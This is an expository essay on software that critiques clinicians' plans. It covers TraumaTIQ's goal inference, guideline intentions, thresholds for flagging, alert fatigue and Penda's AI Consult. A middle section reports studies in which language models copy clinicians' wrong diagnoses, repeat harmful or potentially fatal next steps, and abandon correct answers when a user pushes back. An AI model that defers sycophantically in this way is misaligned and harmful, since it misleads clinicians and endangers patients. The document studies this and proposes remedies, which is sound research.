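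The program then compared the inferred plan with TraumAID's. It looked for neglected goals, actions without a good reason, inferior procedures and steps out of sequence, and ignored differences that were probably harmless. When the surgeon hadn't acted on a goal, the program had no order to interpret, so it used elapsed time to decide when to comment. Gertner, Webber and Clarke's *Upholding the Maxim of Relevance during Patient-Centered Activities* gives the rule of thumb as commenting after about 10% of the time safely available for a goal had passed. The program couldn't tell whether the surgeon had forgotten the goal or decided against it.

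Because TraumaTIQ inferred the surgeon's goal, it could respond differently to the same order. If a patient might have a fractured vertebra and the surgeon ordered a CT scan of the abdomen, TraumaTIQ would suggest an X-ray, which is quicker and cheaper. If a patient with a gunshot wound also had blood in the urine, the kidneys might be injured, and a CT scan can check both the kidneys and the spine. TraumaTIQ would then accept the scan, or suggest it if the surgeon had ordered only an X-ray.

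Gertner also traces the program's comments through a real case, with some of the timing filled in. A patient had a stab wound in the upper abdomen and was barely conscious, but not in shock. TraumAID's goal was to determine whether the knife had gone through the abdominal wall, and after a while TraumaTIQ commented that no one was doing this. The surgeon then ordered a peritoneal lavage, in which doctors wash fluid through the abdomen and examine what comes out. TraumaTIQ inferred that the lavage had the same goal, so it stopped flagging the omission and suggested exploring the wound directly instead. Without the inferred goal, it might have kept flagging the omission and also objected to the lavage as unnecessary.

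Earlier in the case, the surgeon had ordered a tube to draw out the contents of the stomach. The only purpose TraumaTIQ had on record for this was to look for an injury to the oesophagus. TraumAID had already ruled out that injury, so TraumaTIQ flagged the order. Gertner later learned that surgeons often empty the stomach before a lavage. The surgeon in this case went on to order a lavage and may well have been preparing for it. If so, TraumaTIQ flagged the order because it had inferred the wrong goal.

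### How often it found an explanation

Gertner and Webber tested the method on the records of 97 trauma patients, which contained 584 actions. TraumAID's plan already included 350 of these when the surgeon ordered them, so explaining them was trivial. Of the 234 harder cases, TraumaTIQ explained 15 by a goal that TraumAID classed as relevant and 69 by one that might soon become relevant. It found no such goal for the remaining 150, nearly two-thirds of the 234.

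These results fit poorly with the assumption behind the benefit of the doubt. If surgeons who departed from TraumAID's plan were mostly pursuing its goals in other ways, there should have been many more than 15 such orders. Some of the unexplained orders may have been mistakes, but Gertner and Webber mainly blame gaps in the program's knowledge base. Surgeons order some broad tests without one specific goal in mind, and TraumAID had no way to represent a goal as general as "look for chest injuries". Its designers had also left out goals they disapproved of. Because painkillers can mask useful symptoms, TraumAID's plans included them only for a fractured breastbone, so it could not recognise the ordinary aim of relieving pain.

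A more serious limitation is that an explanation can be wrong. The records didn't include the surgeons' reasons, so Gertner could count how often the program found a goal but not how often it found the right one. Gertner planned to question surgeons after future cases and knew of no one who had tested a similar system this way.

The critiques as a whole did better. In an earlier study, three trauma experts had noted errors in the same 97 cases. TraumaTIQ produced 48.3% of the comments that only one expert had made and 70.27% of those that at least two had made. It also produced many comments that none of them had made, but the experts' main task was to rate each case overall, and they noted individual errors only sporadically.

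TraumaTIQ's ranking worked like a rough version of Bayes' rule, with the relevance of a goal as the prior and the surgeon's other orders as evidence. But because it sorted by relevance first, the other orders could never make it accept an explanation that seemed irrelevant. Suppose a surgeon orders antibiotics and has the patient immobilised, when TraumAID has found no reason for either. The only goal in its knowledge base that calls for both is treating an open fracture of the spine. A person would notice that the two orders fit together, but TraumaTIQ would leave both unexplained. Gertner explored a properly Bayesian version, which could have given weight to such a combination, but found the calculations too slow for emergency care. Computers are now much faster, but someone would still need to supply the probabilities for a Bayesian version.

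### Guidelines that state their aims

Software can also compare the clinician's aims with those of a guideline. *Intention-based critiquing of guideline-oriented medical care* (Advani, Lo and Shahar, 1998) presents a tool for reviewing past care. It uses Asbru, a computer language that can record the intentions behind a guideline's steps. An intention in Asbru is a state or action to achieve, maintain or avoid. For a newborn with jaundice, one intention might be to keep bilirubin, the yellow pigment that causes it, below the level at which the baby would need a blood transfusion. A doctor who does this by a method the guideline doesn't list has still met its purpose, despite departing from its steps.

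The same information can also help assess the quality of care. *Medical quality assessment by scoring adherence to guideline intentions* describes a way to score clinicians' actions and patients' outcomes against the intentions behind a guideline. This method produces a score rather than a critique, but the score is fairer than one based only on the guideline's listed steps.

In *Using Critiquing for Improving Medical Protocols*, Marcos, Berger and colleagues translated an American guideline on newborn jaundice into Asbru. They then asked a paediatrician to work through seven written cases and give a reason for each action. Almost all of the actions met the guideline's conditions and timing, but the paediatrician's reasons rarely matched the intentions the researchers had encoded for the guideline.

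The mismatch was mostly in how specific the reasons were. The paediatrician asked where one baby's family came from, to judge the chance of G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition that can make red blood cells break down. The corresponding intention in the guideline was to find out whether any disease was destroying the baby's red cells. Matching the two reasons requires knowing that G6PD deficiency is one such disease. The guideline added to the problem by not stating its intentions, so the researchers had to infer those too.

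A language model has the medical knowledge to connect these two descriptions, which removes one of the main obstacles that Marcos and colleagues faced. But it can't recover an aim that neither the doctor nor the guideline's developers wrote down.

### Asking for a reason with every order

The software could have clinicians enter an indication, the condition that a drug or test is meant to address, with each order instead of guessing it, an approach that borrows from Weed's problem-oriented record. The indication would show whether "MS" was for pain or for preventing seizures. It would also expose some slips. For example, a clinician choosing from a list can easily click on hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, instead of hydroxyzine, which relieves itching. If the indication is "itching", the software can detect the mismatch without any subtle inference.

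Much of the extra work would be wasted, because the purpose of most orders is obvious. Clinicians in a hurry may choose the first plausible item, and the software would treat a careless click as a statement of intent. A list also limits the reasons clinicians can give. The clinician who prescribed metronidazole to reassure a worried mother would probably not find "reassurance" on it, and might choose "suspected parasite" instead. Marcos and colleagues object to systems that make experts choose from predefined actions and intentions, because this hides real differences between a protocol and individual practice.

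Indications also can't explain omissions, since nobody enters a reason for a drug they haven't ordered. For the missing anticoagulant, the software would still have to infer the reason or ask. Indications are most useful for drugs with several common uses or easily confused names.

### When a question is worth asking

A sensible rule is to ask the clinician only when the answer could change the flag and is worth the interruption. If a morphine dose is ten times too high for both pain and breathlessness, the software should flag it without asking which it is for. If the dose is suitable for both, it should neither ask nor flag. TraumaTIQ applied the same reasoning when it left an order without a goal. It was going to flag the order whatever the goal, so finding the surgeon's exact reason would have been wasted effort.

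When the answer does matter, the software can compare the expected harm from staying silent, asking and flagging. Suppose a needless flag does 1 unit of harm, a short question does half as much because it doesn't imply that anyone made an error, and a missed oversight does 10 units. Suppose also that the clinician corrects any oversight once the software raises it. If *p* is the probability of an oversight, the expected harm is 10*p* for silence, 1 − *p* for a flag and 0.5 for a question.

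| Probability of an oversight | Silence | Question | Flag | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.96 | Silence |
| 30% | 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Question |
| 80% | 8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Flag |

For the man with atrial fibrillation, the software would ask before finding the haemorrhage and stay silent afterwards. But 10 is surely too low a value for the harm of missing a chance to prevent a stroke. If the value were 100, the expected harm of silence would be about 4 even after the software found the haemorrhage, and the question would be worth asking. So the decision to stay silent depends at least as much on how bad the error would be as on how likely it is.

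The wording of the question affects what the software learns. "Are you withholding the anticoagulant because of the brain haemorrhage?" makes it easy to say yes, even for a doctor who had not thought about it. "Is there a reason he isn't on an anticoagulant?" is less leading. But the doctor can discover that the haemorrhage was another patient's only if the question mentions it. One solution is to ask the open question first, then show the record of the haemorrhage with its date and source.

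AI Consult can include a question about the clinician's intent only as part of a flag. Microsoft's MAI-DxO generates questions, but they are about the patient, not about why a clinician did something.

A language model may be good at the first kind of question and poor at the second, so the second needs its own test. Researchers could give a model pairs of notes that differ only in whether they explain an omission, and count how often it asks about the omission in each version. They would need both counts, because a model that asked about every note would catch every unexplained omission but would also ask about the explained ones, and clinicians would soon lose patience with it.

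### Does the benefit of the doubt excuse real errors?

A system that looks for good reasons behind a clinician's decisions will often find them, even when the decisions were careless. In the anticoagulation example, if the software didn't flag cases where the probability of an oversight was 4%, it would miss four real oversights in every hundred such patients. It would also make the same generous assumptions about an overworked clinician who makes many errors as about a careful one.

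Marcos and colleagues met this problem in a case where the paediatrician skipped two blood tests that the guideline called for. The baby had a collection of blood under the scalp that might by itself explain the jaundice, which the researchers thought would be a good reason to skip the tests. They did not excuse the omission, because they had guessed this reason themselves and the paediatrician had not told them it.

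Bayes' rule supports their caution. A haemorrhage in the chart lowers the probability of an oversight because it would be there less often if the doctor had simply forgotten. A reason that the software generates without support from the chart is not evidence, since the software could generate it whether or not the doctor had thought of it. The prior of 70% for a deliberate decision already accounts for unrecorded reasons, and counting them again would make almost any omission look deliberate.

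Charity is also less risky when the system uses it only to interpret the plan, not to judge it. TraumaTIQ assumed that the surgeon had ordered the lavage for a good reason, but it still commented that nobody had checked the patient's abdomen for scars, which the surgeon should do before a lavage. The assumed aim gave it a standard for criticising the plan. Similarly, a program can infer that a doctor is treating a child for flu without accepting the diagnosis as correct.

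When a clinician omits something, the system has no action to check against the clinician's assumed aim, so it may conclude too generously that the omission was justified and look no further. That is a good reason for it to ask about dangerous omissions even when they are probably deliberate.

How charitably the system should interpret an order also depends on who wrote it. Gertner intended the assumption for experienced trauma surgeons and warned that it might not hold for students, who more often pursue the wrong goal altogether. Gertner also proposed storing each doctor's preferences and typical errors so that the program could interpret that doctor's orders more accurately. Such a file would also be an evaluation of the doctor. Priors based on the type of case or the level of training would be less accurate for any one doctor, but nobody could use them to rank individual clinicians.

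## How the clinician's reasoning can mislead the assistant

An assistant has to read a clinician's diagnosis and plan to work out what the clinician meant, but reading them can make it more likely to repeat the clinician's error. For example, a family doctor might see a feverish child during a flu epidemic and miss meningitis. If the doctor writes "flu" in the note, the assistant may also attribute the fever and headache to flu, and find nothing wrong with advice to rest. Hiding the diagnosis from the assistant would remove that influence, but then the assistant couldn't comment on the diagnosis or tell what the advice was for.

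ONCOCIN and TraumaTIQ largely avoided this problem. Each program used written rules to produce its own plan, and used the doctor's plan only to compare the two. A language model usually receives the doctor's plan and everything else in one message, as GPT-4o does in AI Consult, and any part of that message can affect its output.

The best-known form of this influence is sycophancy, in which a model openly agrees with the user whether or not the user is right. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) describes a less visible form called content steering, in which a model adopts a clinician's stated ideas in output that appears independent. For example, a doctor might ask for a fresh list of possible diagnoses and get one with flu at the top. The list looks like a second opinion, but the model might have ranked flu much lower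 if the doctor's note hadn't mentioned it. The only way to find out is to run the same case without the doctor's diagnosis.

### The same cases with and without a clinician's opinion

Lopez and colleagues tested how a clinician's reasoning affects models, using 61 Case Records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are published accounts of difficult cases. They cut each account off before the doctors' discussion and gave it to eight models in 21 configurations, which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each configuration worked through every case 20 times under each of three conditions. In the first, it saw the case alone. In the second, it also saw expert reasoning, with a list of possible diagnoses that included the right one and sensible next steps. In the third, the list omitted the right diagnosis, and the next steps were ones that an inexperienced clinician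 might plausibly suggest. When they included a clinician's reasoning, the researchers instructed the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

The models' answers moved towards the clinician's anyway. The median configuration shared three or more diagnoses with the expert's list in 65.8% of runs when working alone, and in 93.5% after seeing the list. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models. The table shows how often the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in the model's list.

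| Model | Case alone | With expert reasoning | With misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5, no extra reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |
| Average change, all 21 configurations | | +20.4 points | −5.4 points |

Expert reasoning helped every configuration, and misleading reasoning significantly harmed 14 of the 21. GPT-4o lost the most, at 29.8 points.

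Part of the gain is only the model repeating the expert, whose list contained the answer and could be copied. The average gain and average loss could also differ even if the models couldn't tell good reasoning from bad. A model that added the clinician's diagnoses to its own would gain from an expert's list and lose nothing from a list with the answer missing. It would lose only if the clinician's diagnoses displaced its own, which can easily happen when the instructions ask for three to seven diagnoses. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate better reasoning from copying. A study could try to separate them by showing the model an expert's comments on the findings with every diagnosis removed.

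The average loss of 5.4 points probably understates the danger for real patients, whose cases are new to the model. Some models' training data may have included the older test cases and their answers, which would make a misleading list less likely to change the models' answers. For 17 configurations, the researchers could compare cases published before and after the model's training data ended. These models scored 0.8 points higher on the newer cases than on the older ones when working alone, but 4.1 points lower when given misleading reasoning.

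An average can also hide cases in which the model is nearly useless as a check. Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o 25 flawed answers that doctors had written about five cases in Everett and colleagues' trial. In three of the cases, GPT-4o still listed the right diagnosis every time. In the fourth, its success rate fell from 100% to 77.5%, and in the fifth from 90% to 2.2%.

### Repeating harmful steps

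Clinicians rated the misleading next steps on a World Health Organization scale of potential harm and judged that 246 could have hurt the patient. The next table gives the share of these steps that a model repeated in at least one of its 20 runs.

| Potential harm | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | Average of all 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 89.8% | 59.3% | 39.0% | 58.4% |
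| Moderate | 87.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% | 54.6% |
| Severe | 90.2% | 37.7% | 31.1% | 41.0% |
| Death | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 32.1% |

Two-thirds of the configurations repeated fewer steps at each higher level of harm, which is somewhat reassuring. The last row covers only 27 steps, so its figures are rough. Steering doesn't explain all the repetition. Gemini 3 Pro's overlap with the harmful steps rose by at most about half a percentage point after it saw them, compared with 34 points for GPT-4o, so Gemini would probably have suggested many of them in some run anyway.

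These models were writing their own plans, whereas a critic is instructed to look for errors, which might make it less likely to adopt a clinician's wrong idea. The rates therefore don't carry over directly to AI Consult. But if a critic does adopt the wrong idea, it will probably raise no flag.

### When the clinician argues back

A clinician who disagrees with a flag may explain why, and a good assistant should withdraw the flag only when the clinician is right. Lopez and colleagues asked each model to choose one final diagnosis. A simulated clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

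| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5, no extra reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26% to 28% | 6% to 7% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o accepted wrong arguments almost as often as right ones, so its agreement is little evidence that the clinician is right. It accepted 78.5% of diagnoses that an expert wouldn't have considered. GPT-5 with reasoning was about four times as likely to accept a right argument as a wrong one, so its agreement is better evidence, but it also rejected most of the right arguments. A critic that behaved this way might keep objecting to the toddler's metronidazole after the clinician had explained that a sibling had tested positive for a parasite.

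GPT-5 without extra reasoning was easier to mislead when an incorrect claim came with reasons. It abandoned a correct diagnosis 45.7% of the time in that case, compared with 16.5% when the claim was a bare assertion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, abandoning a correct diagnosis 42.9% of the time with reasons and 73.9% without. A clinician who has learned how to avoid misleading one model may therefore have to relearn this for another.

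### Keeping the review independent

The most direct remedy is to have the model write down its own diagnosis before it sees the clinician's. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from outside medicine. Eight models scored texts, sometimes with an earlier score included in the background information, and seven of them shifted their ratings towards that score. Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" order for models that conform easily, but they did not test it as a remedy. The first answer would at least have the accuracy of the model working alone, which for GPT-4o is 57% rather than 27%.

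Having the assistant form its own view first gives little protection if it can then revise that view out of deference to the clinician. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models diagnose 1,035 cases, then presented a wrong diagnosis and asked them to reconsider. They attributed the wrong diagnosis either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours with no medical training. Every model ended up less accurate when the source was clinicians rather than neighbours, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. In a control with GPT-5-mini, they changed only the description of the source, and accuracy was still lower with clinicians (64.9% against 71.8%).

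A safer design would keep the model's first answer fixed and compare it with the clinician's in a separate step, much as ONCOCIN did. This needs at least one more call to the model, so the clinician would wait longer. The model would also give its first answer without the context in the clinician's plan. If the plan is where the doctor wrote that a dying patient wants only comfort care, the model will list treatments the patient doesn't want, and the comparison will produce needless flags. The program could show the model the patient's wishes and the aims of care while hiding the diagnosis, if the record stores them separately.

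Even when the diagnosis is hidden from the assistant, the clinician still influences the findings it sees. A doctor who suspects flu will probably write about the fever first and may never examine the neck. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* describes how clinicians who type a question into a chatbot frame the case by choosing which facts to supply. The order of the findings can also matter. *CLIMB* (2026) tested models on simulated patients who each had two equally severe conditions, and GPT-5.6 was about twice as likely to find the condition whose findings came first in the consultation as it was to find the other.

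Another remedy is to run the model many times and keep only the suggestions that appear in more than half of the runs. In Lopez and colleagues' data, this cut the average share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, and of severe ones from 41.0% to 9.7%. These figures overstate the benefit, because the starting figures count a step that appeared even once in 20 runs, while a clinician would normally see only one run. The filter also kept only 73.1% of the experts' helpful steps. It works on errors that vary by chance between runs, but GPT-4o repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps in most of its runs, so the filter would keep them. A critic that used this filter would also lose correct flags that appear in only a few runs, which could include a flag for meningitis.

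A much simpler remedy is to add a sentence before the clinician's reasoning saying that the clinician is not confident in it. Lopez and colleagues tested this on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They also tested an instruction that described the user as inexperienced, and a combination of the two. With each of the three versions, GPT-5 listed the right diagnosis about as often as it did when working alone, and none of them removed the benefit of expert reasoning. On average, the share of moderately harmful steps that the models repeated in most runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. For potentially fatal steps, the share fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%, and one version made GPT-5 repeat more of them at least once.

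The extra sentence takes almost no time to add, but the clinicians who most need it are those who are wrong and feel sure. Relying on them to admit doubt would repeat the problem with Penda's button, so the software would have to add the sentence to every note, even when the clinician had good reason to be confident.

Letting a model reason for longer before answering reduced the loss from misleading reasoning in some model families. The loss fell from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4 for GPT-5 at its higher settings, and from 11.7 to 3.9 for Qwen3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent pattern. Longer reasoning costs more money and takes more time, and in GPT-5 it also came with a tendency to reject correct arguments.

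### Newer models

The newest models in that study, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are about a year old. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including two later ones, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which power the free versions of popular chat assistants. A simulated patient described a case, then insisted over three turns on a wrong diagnosis without adding any facts. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, the nine models adopted it in 32.1% of conversations on average, Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, the rates for these two models were 0% and 2.8%.

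This is a clear improvement, but GPT-5.6 Luna still changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about close diagnoses, mostly to one the patient hadn't suggested. A critic that behaved like this would resist the clinician's error but still be an unreliable guide to the right diagnosis. The rates for a clinician's note could be higher, since Fang and colleagues found that models defer more to clinicians, or lower, since a clinician writing a note states the diagnosis once and doesn't argue.

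### Do the errors compound?

*Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, late 2026) argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's stack rather than cancel out. This could mean that the two tend to make errors on the same patients, or that they do worse together than the clinician would alone.

There is good evidence for the first meaning. Suppose clinicians miss the diagnosis in 20 of every 100 cases and then consult GPT-5 without extra reasoning. It misses 24.5% of diagnoses when it works alone, so if the clinicians' errors had no effect on it, both would miss about 5 of the 100. When given misleading reasoning, it misses 34.9%, so both would miss about 7. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives about 9 without misleading reasoning and 15 with it. Some overlap would remain even if the model never saw the clinician's reasoning. *Artificial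 intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports on a study in which models showed biases familiar from human doctors, often more strongly.

Even so, 15 is fewer than 20. A second opinion that shares only some of the clinician's errors still catches some of the others, provided the clinician accepts its good suggestions.

For the pair to do worse than the clinician alone, the model would have to lead clinicians to abandon correct answers or make them more confident in wrong ones. Bad advice can do harm. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors with access to deliberately flawed suggestions scored 73.3%, while those with access to accurate ones scored 84.9%. But for errors to compound, a clinician's mistake must first influence the model's output, and that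 output must then reinforce the mistake. Lopez and colleagues measured the first effect but did not test how the output affected clinicians.

Everett and colleagues' trial came closer, because doctors in the AI-second group gave the model their own answers, and its analysis then raised their scores much more often than it lowered them. But the scores would not show whether doctors who were already wrong became more certain when the model's analysis matched their answer. To detect that, researchers would have to ask doctors how confident they were before and after seeing the analysis, and check whether those who were wrong went on to order fewer tests.

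## When to raise a flag and what silence conveys

An assistant that independently reviews a clinician's plan can usually only estimate how likely an error is. It might put the chance that a prescription is wrong at 3%, 30% or 90%, and its designers have to decide how high that chance must be to justify interrupting the clinician. This threshold also determines what the clinician can conclude when no flag appears.

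### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a plan contains an error, *B* the expected benefit of a flag if it does, and *C* the cost of a flag if it doesn't. If the choice is only between flagging and staying silent, a flag is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a correct flag does as much good as a false one does harm, the assistant should flag a plan only when an error is more likely than not. If a correct flag does ten times as much good, the threshold falls to 1 in 11, or about 9%. The assistant should then flag a plan just above that threshold even though the plan is probably fine, so many false flags don't prove that a threshold is too low.

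*B* is smaller than the harm the error would do, because a flag helps only if the clinician acts on it. Roughly,

*B* = *h* × *S*,

where *S* is the harm that a correction would prevent and *h* is the chance that the flag leads to a correction the clinician wouldn't have made anyway. The next table shows the resulting thresholds when a false flag costs 1 unit. The values of *S* are invented.

| Error | *S* | Threshold if *h* is 80% | Threshold if *h* is 20% |
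|---|---|---|---|
| A needless vitamin | 2 | 38% | 71% |
| An antibiotic dose too high for damaged kidneys | 20 | 6% | 20% |
| A missed meningitis | 200 | 0.6% | 2.4% |

A single threshold for every kind of error would therefore be a poor choice. The last column also shows that, under the formula, a tool that clinicians ignore should flag less until they have a reason to read its flags again, even though its designers may be tempted to make it flag more.

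Agweyu and colleagues provide some evidence about *h* for AI Consult's red flags. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these flags and found that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The advice was mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases. So *h* could be from about 20% to 77%, depending on how much a partial correction counts. It would be lower if some clinicians would have made the change without the flag.

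*C* includes the seconds spent reading a false flag and the risk that the clinician follows it. It also includes the clinician's reduced attention to later flags, which is easy to overlook because the harm falls on other patients.

Yellow and red flags have different thresholds because they do different amounts of harm when they are wrong. A yellow flag is a bell that the clinician can ignore, so a mistaken one does little harm. It can therefore appear for weaker suspicions, though the clinician is also less likely to act on it. AI Consult doesn't calculate any of these quantities. Its thresholds are implicit in the wording of GPT-4o's instructions, so changing a sentence can move them.

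### A thousand visits

Suppose a tool checks 1,000 visits, of which 50 contain an error. It flags 80% of the visits with errors (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the rest unflagged (its specificity).

| | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No flag | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The tool classifies almost 90% of the visits correctly, but only 40 of its 135 flags (30%) are right. Most visits have no error, so even a small rate of false alarms produces more false flags than true ones. The flags are worth having as a group if 40*B* is greater than 95*C*, so the benefit of a true flag (*B*) must be more than about 2.4 times the harm of a false one (*C*).

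Ten errors remain among the 865 unflagged visits. A visit had a 5% chance of containing an error before the check, and an unflagged visit has a 1.2% chance. In this example, the absence of a flag is therefore evidence that a visit contains no error, though it isn't proof.

Suppose the designers make the tool stricter, which lowers sensitivity to 60% and raises specificity to 98%. The tool then raises 49 flags, of which 30 are right, and misses 20 errors. Clinicians lose 10 true flags and avoid 76 false ones, which is worthwhile if *B* is less than 7.6 times *C*. It could be worthwhile even for more serious errors if clinicians read the rarer flags more carefully. If *h* rose from 40% to 70%, the stricter tool would lead to 21 corrections and the original to 16.

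The results also depend heavily on how common errors are. If 500 of the 1,000 visits contained an error, the original tool would raise 450 flags, and 400 of them (89%) would be correct. But 100 of the 550 unflagged visits (18%) would also contain an error. With errors this common, the tool's flags would deserve more trust and its silence much less. Penda, where physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, is closer to this second case.

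### What alert fatigue does to the benefit

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing many that were not useful. It lowers *h* in the formula, and therefore *B*, even for correct alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how dismissing false alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians also overlook true ones.

Clinicians dismiss a lot of alerts. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings about harmful drug interactions and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of them. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

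However, a clinician who overrides an alert hasn't necessarily ignored it. As *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out, the alert may be a duplicate, or the clinician may have a good reason to go ahead. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. Some may have clicked the most convenient reason on the list, but others probably took the advice and kept the drug.

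In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to measure alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts, which may cause fatigue but doesn't measure it. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A clinic would need to start measuring when it introduced the tool, since a low response rate a year later could have been low from the beginning.

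Evidence is mixed on whether clinicians tire of an alert over time. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received roughly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care. The researchers followed six newly introduced reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance. They also cite an earlier study in which responses to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

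The number of reminders and how often they repeated mattered more in Ancker and colleagues' data. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. If the first figure held exactly, the expected number of accepted reminders in a visit with *n* of them would be proportional to *n* × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹:

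| Reminders per visit | Accepted reminders, relative to a visit with one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 1.20 |

A fourth reminder would reduce the total number accepted, even if it were as useful as the first three. The study compared clinicians with one another rather than experimentally varying the number of reminders, so the exact peak means little. The result still illustrates why a designer can't judge each flag on its own.

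More selective alerts may hold clinicians' attention better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts that appear only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 96% when the patient's record showed no earlier use of such a drug, but only 40% when it did. This difference looks more like clinical judgement than alert fatigue, since the case for a warning is weaker when a patient has already taken the drug safely.

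### How Penda tuned its thresholds

When clinicians first tested AI Consult, it raised too many red flags for gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues say that the missing details were reasonable to ask about, but that acting on every flag would have required too large a change in how clinicians took notes. In the formula, *p* was high but *h* was low. Penda therefore relaxed the threshold for history. It still used red for missing vital signs, and added worked examples to make sure that GPT-4o flagged them.

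Another problem came from the timing of checks rather than the threshold. While a clinician was typing notes, a red window could appear about an earlier stage of the visit. The software treated the click that acknowledged this window as a sign that the notes were finished, so it checked the half-written notes, found gaps and showed another red window. Engineers ended the loop by preventing that click from starting a check. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a similar hospital alert about unverified medications, which appears if a doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it. Such alerts are accurate but have almost no benefit, because somebody is about to supply the missing information.

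After launch, Penda removed AI Consult's requests for tests that the clinics didn't have and for history that they didn't routinely collect. In the first two weeks, about 13% of clinicians' ratings of its responses were "thumbs down". That share later settled between 4% and 7%, though clinicians rated only one response in eight.

Red flags were still common. At the start of the study, about 45% of visits set off at least one on the first check of some part of the record. Penda tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part was still red. At first this rate was 35% to 40%, about the same as for clinicians who couldn't see the flags. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and sent each one their own rate and their rank among colleagues. The rate for this group fell to 20%, while the rate for clinicians who couldn't see the flags stayed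 at 40%.

This improved *h* greatly, but it also made the flags something like a verdict. A clinician can lower the rate by correcting the plan or by editing the note until the colour changes, and the rate alone doesn't show which happened. The rate is therefore a better measure of whether clinicians respond to flags than of whether the thresholds are right.

### What the absence of a flag can mean

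An assistant may miss an error because the check did not run, the record lacks the fact that would have revealed the error, or the estimated likelihood of an error fell just below the threshold. Penda's patient safety reports include examples of several of these problems. A clinician who sees no flag may conclude that the plan is sound.

In one report, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red flags that recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Early in the rollout, however, red flags didn't always appear on the screen and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In three other reports, two of them from clinicians without the tool, the record lacked the necessary details or the patient left before care was complete. In three more, the tool failed to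 suggest a safer course. One of those patients received a drug unsafe in early pregnancy, and another had a positive test for a stomach infection that the clinician missed.

Penda's green tick addresses only one of these problems, by showing that a check has run. In the example of 1,000 visits with 50 errors, suppose the check silently fails in a fifth of visits. Without a tick, clinicians see no flag in 892 visits, and 18 of those (2.0%) contain an error. With a tick, they can separate the 692 visits that passed the check, where the error rate is 1.2%, from the 200 unchecked visits, where it is still 5%. The tick is useful as long as clinicians understand that it means only "checked, nothing flagged".

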